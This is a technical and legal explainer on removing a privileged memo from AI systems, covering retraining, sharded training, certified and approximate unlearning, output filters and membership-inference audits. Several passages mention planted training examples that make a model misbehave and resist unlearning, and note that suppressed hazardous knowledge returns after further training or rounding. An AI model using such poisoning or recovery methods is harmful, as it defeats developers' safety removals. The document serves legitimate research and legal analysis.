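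In version A, the private tool, ordinary deletion removes the memo completely if it reaches everything the tool made from the file. A retrieval store usually holds passages from each document and, for each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning for searching. The tool may also have saved summaries and earlier answers, and an AI agent may have written notes based on the memo. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) warns that such leftovers can bring information back after someone deletes the source. The administrator should therefore search for the memo again after the store next rebuilds its index.

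In version B, the opponent deletes the adapter and trains a new one without the memo. This is exact unlearning, which means retraining all or part of a model so that the result is what training without the document would have produced. It is practical here because the adapter is trained only on one case's documents, not on the vast collection used to train the main model. Some developers merge an adapter into the main weights to speed up answers, and they would first have to restore the original weights from a saved copy.

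### Returning to a checkpoint

In version C, the consumer service, the memo has influenced the shared model. The provider can go back to the last checkpoint it saved before training on the memo, remove the memo from the training data and repeat the rest of the training. Without such a checkpoint, it has to retrain from the beginning. Either way, the memo contributes nothing to the new weights, so this is also exact unlearning.

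The amount of training to repeat depends on when the model first met the memo. If one copy came up at a random point, half of the training lies after it on average. With several copies, the provider has to go back to the earliest, and the average share to repeat is

m / (m + 1)

for m copies. That is 50 percent for one copy, 95 percent for 20, and 98 percent for the 60 copies in the e-mail thread described earlier.

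Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, derived this figure and tested the method on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. During training, X's software logged which examples went into each step, in what order and with what random settings. X then deleted 1,013 of 20,256 training records at random and reran the training from the log, with a blank in place of each deleted record. All 2.78 billion weights in the new model matched those from a separate reference run that had ignored the same records. But one of the deleted records had appeared almost at the start of training, so the rerun took nearly as long as the original, 3,136 seconds against 3,183. In a test on a smaller model where the deleted records all appeared late, X had to repeat only 41 percent of the steps.

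Each of these runs used a single processor, and X did not test the method on the large clusters that train commercial models. The method also requires a log kept from the start. A provider without one can still remove the memo by retraining from a clean checkpoint, but it can't show an exact match.

X also found that there is no single "model without the document". Two training runs that both left out the deleted records produced different weights, because one closed up the gaps the records left and the other filled them with blanks. A court order should therefore require training without the memo, rather than specify the resulting weights.

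The main obstacle is the amount of computing that retraining requires. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on 512 high-end processors for three days, or about 37,000 processor-hours. Repeating half of that training to remove one two-page memo would take more than 18,000 processor-hours, and leading commercial models are much larger. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *AI model disgorgement*, suggest that providers leave the data most likely to need removal until near the end of training, so that less has to be repeated. Customers' conversations would be an obvious candidate, and a provider that used them only in a final stage would have to repeat only that stage.

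Achille and colleagues note that retraining, even on the same data, can change a model's behavior enough to disrupt products built on the old one. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) shows that someone who kept the old model, or a record of its token probabilities, can compare it with the new one and extract considerably more of the removed text. The provider should therefore lock up every checkpoint trained on the memo, but it cannot do this if it has already published the weights.

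### Sharded training

A developer can make later removal cheaper by dividing the training data in advance. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known design in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) and called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works like this:

1. Divide the documents at random into groups called shards, with each document in only one shard.
2. Divide each shard into slices.
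3. Train a separate model on each shard in stages: on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on until the last stage uses every slice. Save a checkpoint after each stage.
4. To answer a question, put it to all the models and combine their answers, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.
5. To remove a document, delete it from its slice, go back to the checkpoint saved before that slice came in, and repeat the later stages for that one model.

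Suppose the opponent had divided its 400,000 documents into 20 shards of 20,000, and each shard into 10 slices of 2,000. The first stage of training uses one slice, and each later stage adds one more until the tenth uses all ten. If every stage makes the same number of passes through its data, training one model takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of work.

If the memo is in the tenth slice, the developer repeats only the last stage, which is 10 units or 18 percent of that model's training. If it is in the first slice, the developer repeats all 55. The average over the ten possible positions is 38.5 units, or 70 percent. The other 19 models never saw the memo and stay as they are, so the average cost is 70 percent of one-twentieth, or 3.5 percent of the whole training. For S shards of R slices, the general formula is

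share to repeat = (1/S) × (2/3 + 1/(3R))

Most of the reduction in retraining comes from the shards, because the developer has to repeat at least two-thirds of the affected model's training on average, however many slices it uses.

This design saves much less retraining when a document has duplicates. If the 60 copies of the memo's text were assigned to the 20 shards at random, about 19 shards would contain at least one, and the developer would have to retrain nearly all of the models. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the advantage over full retraining disappeared once the number of documents to remove exceeded about three times the number of shards. A law firm using this design should put an e-mail thread and all its copies in the same shard.

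Dividing the data also makes each model weaker, because it learns from less. In *Machine Unlearning*, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over 5 percentage points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 image categories, the share of images whose correct category was among the system's top five guesses fell by about 16 points with majority voting and 12 with averaging. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports a smaller loss on a sentence-classification task, where going from 5 to 200 shards lowered accuracy from 80.7 to 78.6 percent and reduced the time to retrain one shard's model from 0.19 seconds to 0.0035.

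These are small models that choose among fixed labels. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls designs like SISA rarely practical for large language models, because they need special training software and far more storage. The example above would require 200 checkpoints. A checkpoint of X's largest model, with its training state, takes up 11 gigabytes, so 200 for a model of that size would take up about 2.2 terabytes. The developer would also have to run 20 models to answer each question, and each would have learned from only a twentieth of the text. A provider also cannot apply the design to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way.

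FlexOlmo shows a more practical way to divide a language model. Shi and colleagues trained a shared base on public text, then trained a separate module, called an expert, on each of seven other collections, such as news and mathematics. The finished model routes each token to particular experts. An owner can withdraw its data by removing its expert, without retraining the model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks.

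The FlexOlmo paper also measured how much training text could be extracted from each model. Each model was given the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations of each. The model trained only on public text produced a near-exact continuation for 0.1 percent of the documents, although it had never seen them, because some openings have only one likely continuation. The figure was 0.7 percent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert and 1.6 percent for a conventional model trained on the mathematics collection.

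Removing an expert removes everything its owner contributed, so the design works well for a law firm that trains a separate expert for each case. It does not help remove a single memo mixed in with millions of users' conversations.

### Certified removal

Certified removal doesn't retrain the model. It adjusts the weights and comes with a mathematical proof that the result is close to what retraining would have produced. Training and removal both involve random choices, so the guarantee compares probabilities. Let U be the model after removal, R the model retrained without the document, and B any set of possible models, such as all those that complete the memo's settlement sentence correctly. The guarantee is that for every B,

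Pr[U is in B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R is in B] + δ

and the same with U and R exchanged. The number ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ in proportion, and δ is a small extra allowance. When both are zero, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, call the method exact.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. Suppose retraining has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that completes the settlement sentence. With ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, the chance after certified removal is at most about 1.1 percent. With ε = 5, the formula gives a limit of 148 percent, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 100 percent. A provider that tells a court its removal is "certified" should therefore also give the values of ε and δ.

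An early method, by Guo and colleagues, estimates where the weights would have settled without the document. For a model with a single weight, the calculation is roughly

new weight = old weight + (slope of the document's error ÷ curvature of the error on all other documents)

The curvature measures how quickly the slope changes with the weight. Because the estimate is slightly wrong, the method also uses random noise to hide the document's remaining influence.

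This works for simple models whose error has one lowest point, so the calculation has a single target. A large language model's error has many low points, so the proof doesn't apply. For more complex models, Guo and colleagues trained part of the system on public data and gave no guarantee for that part. *IDSISA* (2026) describes a newer method by Koloskova and colleagues that avoids these assumptions. The method trains the model further on the retained data while adding noise, and it applies to neural networks in general.

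The noise also damages what the model learned from other documents. Achille and colleagues explain that a faster, rougher estimate needs more noise to cover its errors, and more noise makes the model less accurate. The proof holds only if the provider's software meets its assumptions. Bogen and colleagues point out that practical versions often don't, in which case the method may still work well but no longer has the guarantee. A guarantee for the memo alone also wouldn't cover the 60 copies in the e-mail thread.

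### Approximate unlearning

Most methods for large language models come with no proof. Approximate unlearning alters the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had not seen the document. The simplest version, gradient ascent, is ordinary training with one sign reversed:

new weight = old weight + step size × slope of the memo's error

Each step therefore makes the memo's text less likely. But gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the error grows without limit as the text's probability approaches zero. Long after the model has stopped reproducing the memo, the program keeps changing weights that the model also uses for everything else.

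Developers therefore train on other text at the same time. This retain data is a sample of what the model should still know, and the program tries to minimize

(a × error on the retain data) − (b × error on the memo)

where a and b set the balance between keeping and removing. In version B, the best retain data would be properly produced documents that resemble the memo, such as other letters about the same dispute. These show the program which names and phrases the model may keep.

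Negative preference optimization, or NPO, deals with the stopping problem directly. It compares the probability the model now gives to the memo's text with the probability the original model gave it. If r is the first divided by the second, NPO minimizes

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. The result is gradient ascent with each step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. With β = 0.1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the passage is ten billion times less likely than before. That sounds extreme, but for a passage of 50 tokens it only means making each token 37 percent less likely. The pressure on the weights thus fades as the text becomes unlikely.

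Neither method aims to match a similar model trained without the memo, which is the right target. In the earlier settlement example, successful unlearning should lower the probability of the figure "3" from 0.6 to about 0.05, the level in such a model. If gradient ascent lowers it to one in a million, the model almost never gives a number that an ordinary model would sometimes give, and that gap points to the secret. Achille and colleagues warn of this Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention to it.

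These methods also need the memo's text, because they calculate the slope of the model's error on that text. Retraining needs only enough information to identify the memo and leave it out. A company that asks a provider for approximate unlearning may therefore have to give the provider the privileged document again, under an order that limits who can see it.

### What the benchmarks found

Researchers compare these methods on standard tests called benchmarks. TOFU, from 2024, contains 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. A researcher trains a model on all of them, then tries to remove some, such as 400. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere. TOFU compares the result with a model trained only on the rest, by measuring how much more likely each model is to give correct answers than wrong ones.

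MUSE, from the same year, uses news articles and books. It tests whether a model still reproduces the removed text, whether it can still answer questions about it, whether its training on that text can still be detected, and whether it keeps its other abilities. It also tests larger and repeated removals.

On TOFU, NPO balanced forgetting and keeping better than gradient ascent, according to Xu and colleagues. Giving the retain data more weight improved both at first, but beyond a certain point the model forgot less. In OpenUnlearning, a 2025 comparison, the ranking of methods depended heavily on the scoring. SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, had the best overall balance. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal response to the unwanted text, removed more of the memorized text than SimNPO but did more damage to the model's other abilities. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with retain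 data, suppressed the text strongly but scored worse on privacy because the resulting model differed too much from a retrained one. GradDiff moved ahead when the scoring left privacy out.

A 2026 study of computer code shows the same trade-off. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tried to make models forget outdated programming commands while still using the current ones. These are its scores for one model on one group of tasks:

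| Method | Outdated commands (lower is better) | Current commands (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.3 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| NPO | 17.9 | 14.1 |
| SimNPO | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Gradient ascent and SimNPO removed nearly all of the outdated commands, but also most of the current ones. NPO kept the useful knowledge but left about half of what it was meant to remove. A party clawing back a memo would worry most about how much of it remains (second column), and the provider's other customers about how much useful knowledge is lost (third column).

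Recent methods have improved the balance. ReGLU, which Xu and colleagues describe, confines the changes to a small set of added weights and steers them away from what the model uses to process the retain data. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge, it lowered a model's accuracy to 35.1 percent, against 38.1 percent for a rival method, and the model kept at least 95 percent of its general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduced a method that stops once enough of the unwanted text is unlikely. Larger models reproduced more text word for word before removal, but they did not consistently retain more of it afterward. This is encouraging for version C because commercial models tend to be large.

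All of this evidence concerns sets of texts, whereas a clawback usually concerns one document. Removing one memo takes a smaller change to the weights than removing 400 questions, so it may do less damage to other knowledge. But TOFU's standard test compares hundreds of answers, and a two-page memo might support only a dozen or so questions, too few to reveal a modest remaining influence. The models in these benchmarks were also usually trained on the text several times, which makes them more like version B's adapter than version C's shared model.

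Benchmarks may also miss a document's influence on a model beyond its wording. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments in which researchers planted examples that caused a model to misbehave, then used unlearning methods to try to remove exactly those examples. The misbehavior often remained. If a memo has changed the advice a model gives about settlement, stopping the model from quoting the memo may leave the changed advice in place.

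### When removed text comes back

Approximate unlearning can hide text without removing it, and further training can then bring the text back. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a small amount of further training was enough. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which researchers seemed to have removed hazardous biological knowledge from a model, but further training on harmless, unrelated text restored it.

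Storing a model at lower precision can have the same effect. Providers often round the weights so that a model takes less memory and runs faster. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.5 and erases the change. Removal methods that try to leave the rest of the model intact make small changes, which are the easiest to erase by rounding.

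Both are routine steps in running a commercial model, so a memo can reappear without anyone attacking the model. A provider might test the shared model in March and truthfully tell the court that it found no trace of the memo, then release a compressed version in April that can again complete the settlement sentence. Any promise to a court should therefore cover later versions and require new tests after each change.

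Some methods are designed to prevent this. One, described by Xu and colleagues, alternates between trying to recover the removed knowledge and training the model to resist the attempt. It protects best against the kinds of recovery used in that training. Exact unlearning doesn't have this weakness, because a model that never learned from the memo has nothing hidden to recover. If further training makes such a model produce the memo's advice, the advice came from other documents.

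### Output filters

An output filter stops a model from showing certain text but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The provider could block any answer that repeats eight or more consecutive words from the memo, or train a second model to recognize the memo's advice. It could apply the filter to everyone or only to the opponent's account. A filter costs little and can start within days, so it is useful while a court is still considering the privilege claim.

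A filter needs a record of what to block. Bogen and colleagues observe that an operator may therefore have to keep the information it wants to hide. A provider that deletes the memo everywhere else might still hold it in the filter. Storing hashes of short word sequences would avoid keeping readable text, but hashes match only exact wording, so a paraphrase of the lawyers' advice would pass.

Refusals can also reveal information. If a model will discuss settling at $2 million or $4 million but declines at $3 million, the opponent learns the figure. Another technique leaves the weights unchanged and adds the unwanted examples, with altered answers, to every prompt. For a privileged memo, this would send parts of it through the system each time anyone asked a question.

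A filter works only in the system that runs it. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights can simply leave it out.

### Removing data and suppressing answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from conflating removal, which takes the effect of training data out of a model's weights, with suppression, which keeps certain content out of its answers. A filter can suppress the memo without removing it. Even after a provider removes the memo, the model can still produce its content if it learned that content from other training data. In the researchers' example, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw him, because its training data included photographs that people had taken at Disney World and licensed for reuse.

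X reports a similar case, in which exact removal of 400 TOFU questions left the model's preference for correct answers to them almost unchanged. X warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the experiment didn't measure what the model knew before it learned the questions. The result does show that a model can pass the strictest test of removal while a test of its answers shows hardly any change.

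The argument has three further parts. A user can type removed information back into a conversation, and the model can then reason about it. No method controls what people do with an answer. And both removal and suppression can unintentionally affect other material. Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning won't deliver full legal compliance and doubt that the technology will improve much soon. They advise judges to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps and not to expect perfect results.

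Marino and colleagues give a more hopeful answer. They accept that output filters are a separate subject, but they think researchers and lawmakers can close many of the gaps by working on specific legal duties. Their example is the European Union's AI Act, under which a developer might use unlearning to correct a model that learned from mislabeled data. The unlearning would succeed if the model became accurate enough. Their argument is persuasive for that purpose, but less so for a clawback, where the duty concerns one particular document and a general improvement doesn't count.

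Yoon and colleagues accept the distinction and would go further, reserving the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data. They grant that keeping a secret out of the answers is often enough when control of the answers is the only goal. In response to the objection that retraining a large model for comparison is too expensive, they say a provider should use the best substitute, such as a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the data, and disclose that it has done so.

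A clawback's duty to destroy copies calls for removal, and its ban on use also calls for control over what the model tells the opponent. But the ban doesn't cover information from other sources. If a model retrained without the memo still suggests settling near $3 million because it has learned how similar cases ended, the company has no grounds to object, and a filter that blocked the suggestion would give the company more protection than the law does. Under *Kastigar*, prosecutors could likewise use evidence from an independent source.

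The advice about reasonable steps fits the recipient's duty to retrieve what it has passed on, including the shared model in version C, but not its duty to deal with copies it still holds. An opponent that controls an adapter containing the memo should therefore delete or sequester the adapter, and should not be able to meet this duty with a filter or a round of gradient ascent.

For version C, a provider could combine methods by filtering the opponent's account at once, trying approximate unlearning on the current model, and leaving the memo out of the data for the next model it trains from a clean starting point. Providers replace their models regularly, so the last step may cost little extra. Until the next model is available, the opponent's lawyers would have to avoid using the current one for work on the case.

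The table compares the methods by the effects of a clawback. It leaves out waiver, which no technical method affects.

| Method and case | Copies the recipient holds | Copies passed on | Further use by the AI system | What to keep under seal for the judge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files and index entries (A) | Removed, if summaries and notes go too | Provider must also clear logs and backups | Ended | The memo | Administrator's time |
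| Delete the adapter and train a new one (B) | Removed | Unaffected, if anyone shared the adapter | Ended | The memo and the old adapter | One training run on the case documents |
| Retrain from a checkpoint (C) | Unaffected | Removed from the new model | Ended in the new model | The old checkpoints | On average half the training for one copy, nearly all for 60 |
| Sharded training (B or C, if planned in advance) | Removed in B | Removed in C | Ended | The old model for that shard | 3.5 percent of training in the example, plus lower accuracy and many models to run |
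| Certified removal (C, but proven mainly for simpler models) | Unaffected | Removed within the limits set by ε and δ | Limited to the same degree | The memo and the old weights | Moderate computing, plus accuracy lost to noise |
| Approximate unlearning (C) | Unaffected | Uncertain, and the text may return | Reduced, but changed advice may remain | The memo, which the provider needs for the work | A short training run, possible damage to the model, and repeated tests |
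| Output filter (C) | Unaffected | Not removed | Known wording blocked, but paraphrases may pass | The memo or data derived from it, inside the filter | Low, but continues as long as the model is in use |

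## Testing a model for traces of the document

A provider that says it has removed the memo can let an expert examine the model. The expert may be limited to a chat window, or may also get the model's token probabilities or copies of its weights from before and after the removal. More access allows better tests, but with every test it is easier to show that the removal failed than to confirm that it worked.

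### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

The expert has to decide whether the provider trained this model on the memo. After approximate unlearning, nobody disputes that the model once learned from the memo, so the expert has to decide instead whether it behaves like a model that was never trained on it.

A test can produce a false positive, which indicates a trace of the memo in a clean model, or a false negative, which indicates no trace in a model that has one. The provider worries about false positives and the privilege holder about false negatives.

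Statistical tests start from the assumption that the model is clean and reject it only if the evidence would be very unlikely in a clean model. A weak test therefore returns a clean result nearly every time. Suppose a test wrongly flags one clean model in 1,000 but catches only one in 100 of the models that learned the memo. It clears 99.9 percent of the clean models and 99 percent of those that learned the memo, so passing it is almost no evidence that a model is clean. If it caught 99 in 100, a clean result would be about 100 times as likely from a clean model as from one with a trace. An expert who reports only the false-positive rate therefore omits the detection rate, which the privilege holder needs to interpret a clean result.

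*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the tests into behavioral ones, which look at a model's responses, and parametric ones, which look at its weights or quantities computed from them. It points out that a model can pass one test and fail another, and that a provider could show only the results that favor it. The parties should therefore agree on the tests before anyone runs them.

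### Trying to extract the memo

The most direct check is to run the memorization test described earlier on the model after the removal. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a way to score sampled continuations by the short word sequences they share with the true ending.

A long, distinctive match is strong evidence that the model retains text from the document, but a failure to reproduce the text is much harder to interpret. The shared model in version C probably couldn't recite the memo even before the removal, so its failure afterward would not be evidence of removal. The expert should run the same prompts on the old model for comparison. If the old model completes the settlement sentence in 51 of 100 attempts and the new one in 3, the removal has changed something. If neither completes it, the test can't show whether the removal worked.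 The provider must also switch off any output filter, which would hide the memo's text even if the model were unchanged.

In *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024) try to reconstruct training examples from a model's weights, before and after unlearning, rather than by prompting it. They found that some unlearning methods based on further training seemed to increase the influence of the examples they were supposed to remove. Their technique assumes labeled training examples, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model trained on running text.

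### Membership inference

Membership inference looks for a fainter trace. A model usually has a lower error on text it was trained on, even if it can't recite that text. The simplest test measures the average error on the memo and compares it with a fixed threshold. But legal letters are full of stock phrases that any model predicts well, so the threshold will flag some letters the model never saw. A better score subtracts the error of a reference model:

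score = tested model's error on the memo − reference model's error on the memo

If the two errors are 2.2 and 2.4, the score is −0.2. Whether that is a large difference depends on how much the error varies between models for other reasons. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed a way to find out, called the likelihood-ratio attack:

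1. Train many comparison models in the same way as the tested one, each on a random half of the available documents, so that about half of the models learn from the memo.
2. Record each comparison model's error on the memo, keeping the models that had the memo apart from those that did not.
3. Work out how common the tested model's error is in each group, and divide:

likelihood ratio = probability of this error with the memo ÷ probability of this error without it

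Suppose the errors follow bell curves that average 2.2 with the memo and 2.4 without it, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A tested model with an error of 2.2 then has a ratio of about 1.65. A judge who began with even odds that the memo was in the training data should raise that probability to about 62 percent, which is far from proof.

Carlini and colleagues also objected to judging such tests by their average accuracy, because a test can be right fairly often without identifying any single document confidently. They recommended counting the members a test finds when it wrongly flags at most one in 1,000 non-members. By that measure, their method was ten times as powerful as earlier ones.

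The attack needs so many comparison models that researchers long tried it only on small systems. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on web text. They used 128 comparison models for each main experiment. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen training document as more likely to have been in the training data than a randomly chosen document that wasn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

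When models were trained with the usual single pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model, although it did not fall steadily with size. Going from 128 to 256 comparison models improved the result by only 0.2 percent, so adding more would hardly have helped. These figures are close to the best an expert could hope for, because someone testing a commercial model would normally have to use a weaker method.

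Repeated training on the same data made detection easier. For one small model, two passes through half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The test is therefore more likely to work on an adapter trained several times on the same case documents than on a shared model trained on the memo once. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how vulnerable a document is to membership inference and how easy it is to extract, so an expert who fails to extract the memo still has a reason to try membership inference.

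*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives several reasons for the weak signal. One document's effect is diluted among vast amounts of other text, and suitable comparison data are hard to assemble. Near-duplicates also make it unclear what counts as being in the training data, because a text that was never included may overlap heavily with one that was.

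In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine an auditor telling a judge that a test has found a document in a company's model. The company responds by running the test on very similar documents that it never used for training, and the test flags many of those too. In the memo example, the provider could do this with other letters from the same lawyers about the same dispute. The test may show only that the model learned from something like the memo.

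### The missing counterfactual

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection, that an outsider can't measure the test's false-positive rate for a large commercial model. Suppose a developer collects a document, then flips a coin to decide whether to train on it. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test flags the document when the developer left it out. Measuring that rate requires training models without the document, which an outsider can't do because the training data and methods are secret and the computing is too expensive.

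Researchers have tried to get around this by running the test on documents the model can't have seen, such as news published after its training ended. But the test may then detect only the difference between old and new text. Hayes and colleagues make the same criticism of studies that reported an AUC of about 0.8. Choosing more closely matched documents reduces this problem, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the resulting test has little power and few people can use it.

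Even a perfect match would not be enough. Suppose that half of all models trained without the memo have a very low error on it, while none of them has a low error on other documents. An expert who checks the test on those other documents will see no false positives, even though the test's false positive rate for the memo is 50 percent.

A third approach compares a published text with the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reject it because publication affects what other people write, and the model may have learned from their writing. That objection is weaker for a privileged memo, which few people ever saw. But the differences between a final memo and its drafts are not purely random, and e-mails that quote only the final version would still distort the comparison.

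The argument is convincing for an outsider who can only chat with the model, as the company is in version C unless the provider cooperates. It is weaker in version B, where the opponent knows exactly which documents went into the adapter and can train others without the memo. If none of 100 memo-free adapters triggered the test, the true false-positive rate would probably be below 3 percent. To estimate that rate for the shared model, the provider would have to repeat an enormous training run many times. A checkpoint from before the memo helps, but it provides only one of the many comparison models required.

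Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: extracting a long passage, detecting a statistical watermark that the owner put into the text, and finding a random marker. The last works by ranking. If a publisher gives each article a random nine-digit number, an expert can compare the model's error on the true number with its error on all the alternatives. A model that never saw the number has no reason to favor it, so

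false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible markers

where k is the lowest rank that counts as a detection. With a billion possible numbers, a rank in the top 1,000 would happen by chance at most once in a million times. Nobody has to train another model to calculate this. The $3 million figure can't serve as such a marker, because lawyers don't choose settlement figures at random and a model may favor round numbers anyway.

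### Marking documents before anyone trains on them

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) described Athena, an early system that used marks of this general kind to check deletion. It was designed for models that sort images or news articles into categories. Some users hide a private pattern in part of their data and give those items a false label. A model trained on the data learns to give the false label to items with the pattern. After asking for deletion, each of these users submits new items with the same pattern and counts the false labels.

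In the news test, a model that still contained a user's data gave the false label 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for a model without it. Over 30 queries, that is about 29 false labels compared with 8. The chance of wrongly concluding that the data was still there was below one in 1,000, as was the chance of wrongly concluding that it was gone. But the participating users, 5 percent of the total, had each marked half of their data before handing it over.

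The scheme has other weaknesses. Xu, Zhu and Zhou note that it can check only items marked in advance, and that later training or pruning of the model can destroy the mark. Nobody plans a mistaken production, so a company would have to mark everything it produced.

The company could not use Athena's method. For news articles, the method's users replaced four of the last 15 words, and a party can't rewrite evidence before handing it over. But the company could add a marker outside the text. Litigants already stamp each page with a running number, called a Bates number. Bates numbers would not work as random markers, because a model could predict one from its neighbors. A second stamp with a random nine-digit number would meet the statistical conditions and leave the document's words unchanged. The parties could agree to the stamp in the order that governs production, and the company would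 keep a sealed record of which number went on which document.

Such a stamp might still fail. A lawyer might paste only the body of the memo into a chat window, without the stamp, or the provider's software might strip out strings of digits. The model may also not learn a number that appears only twice, once on each page. Stamping the same number on all 400,000 documents would make it much easier to learn, but finding it would show only that the model had learned from the production, most of which the opponent was entitled to have. If the number no longer ranks highly after a removal, the provider may have removed only the number and left the advice.

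### Comparing the model with a retrained one

The best baseline is a model retrained without the document. The expert can also use it to check the test itself, because a test that finds a trace of the document in that model is faulty.

In *Deletion You Can Check* (November 2026), Gulati and Wunder found that a common test for traces of training data can strongly separate two groups of records even when the model was trained on neither. They trained adapters for two small language models on 1,000 records, in six passes, then retrained them on 800 of the records. They then tried to tell the 200 omitted records from records that neither version had seen. For the retrained adapters, the AUC should have been close to 0.5, which would mean the test could not tell the two groups apart. It was about 0.47 for both models on summaries of scientific papers, but on passages from books it was 0.122 for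 one model and 0.257 for the other.

The likely cause was that the two groups came from different kinds of books. Rerunning the second test with unused passages from the same source as the omitted ones raised the AUC from 0.257 to 0.523. For the memo, the comparison documents should therefore be similar letters that the model has never seen.

Gulati and Wunder then used the valid comparison to judge three families of approximate methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, each combined with training on retained data. A method had to meet these conditions in the same run:

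- The AUC had to be between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The error on the removed records had to rise at least half as much as retraining raised it, while the error on the other records moved by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, could rise by no more than 10 percent on either retained or new text.

Retraining passed in all three runs, but no tested setting of any approximate method did. Several settings of gradient ascent brought the AUC close to 0.5, but they also ruined the model, raising perplexity on the retained records to between 13 and 49 million times its earlier level. A broken model treats all documents alike, so anyone relying on membership inference alone would have wrongly concluded that the forgetting had succeeded.

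Ordinary updates can also resemble removal. When the researchers trained an adapter on 200 new records and deleted nothing, the error on the records that were supposed to be removed still rose 13 percent as much as it did after retraining. An expert who sees a small rise in error after an update can't assume that the provider tried to remove anything.

These models were small, and the results cover only the settings tested. The statistics also compare hundreds of records, whereas one memo gives only one score. An expert can compare that score with the scores of similar letters but can't calculate a meaningful AUC from it alone.

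An expert who has the models from before and after the removal can also check whether the provider removed the right document, by looking for text whose error rose unusually far. The two best tests in the study had an AUC of at least 0.9936. Yet the researchers projected that if there were one deleted record for every 100 others, only 37 to 79 percent of the records that these tests flagged would be deleted ones. The reason is arithmetic:

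share of flags that are correct = πt ÷ (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of records deleted, t is the share of deleted records that the test flags, and f is the share of other records that it flags by mistake. If t is 95 percent and f is only 1 percent, fewer than half of the flags are correct, because the other records far outnumber the deleted ones. This is a bigger problem when someone searches a whole production for signs of deletion than when the expert checks one named memo.

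### Testing the removal method many times

An expert can also test a provider's removal method on data chosen for the purpose. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) describes one such test. In each round, the auditor picks half of a pool of documents at random, trains a model on them together with other data, and applies the method to remove them. The auditor never trains the model on the other half. A statistical program then examines the resulting model and guesses which documents in the pool it was trained on.

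If the method works, the guesses should be no better than chance. The researchers convert any success beyond chance into a minimum value for ε, the number that limits how far a certified method's results may differ from those of retraining. If a provider claims ε = 1 for a method with a measured minimum of 10, the test shows with 95 percent confidence that the claim is false.

On an image-sorting task, two methods without a guarantee, gradient ascent and further training on the retained data, had minimum ε values of about 80 to 86. As the earlier example showed, even an ε of 5 can be too large to rule anything out. Another method had a proof, but it covers only models whose error has a single low point. The model tested here doesn't meet that condition, and the method's minimum ε was 142.5, the highest in the comparison.

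The results were less clear for text. On a small model trained on Shakespeare's characters, the minimum was 16.06 for further training on retained data but only 0.17 for gradient ascent. The same method left an obvious trace in one setting and almost none in another, so an auditor would learn little about a language model from an audit on images.

A low minimum doesn't confirm a guarantee either. One certified method had a minimum of about zero even with its guaranteed ε set to 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. The method may have removed the data far better than guaranteed, or the auditor may have missed what remained. The audit also took about 60 rounds of training and removal for each method without a guarantee. The opponent in version B could run that many rounds on an adapter, but a provider could not do so on a large shared model.

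### Looking inside the model

As a model reads text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The answer comes only from the last step, so information about a document can remain in the activations after it has disappeared from the answers.

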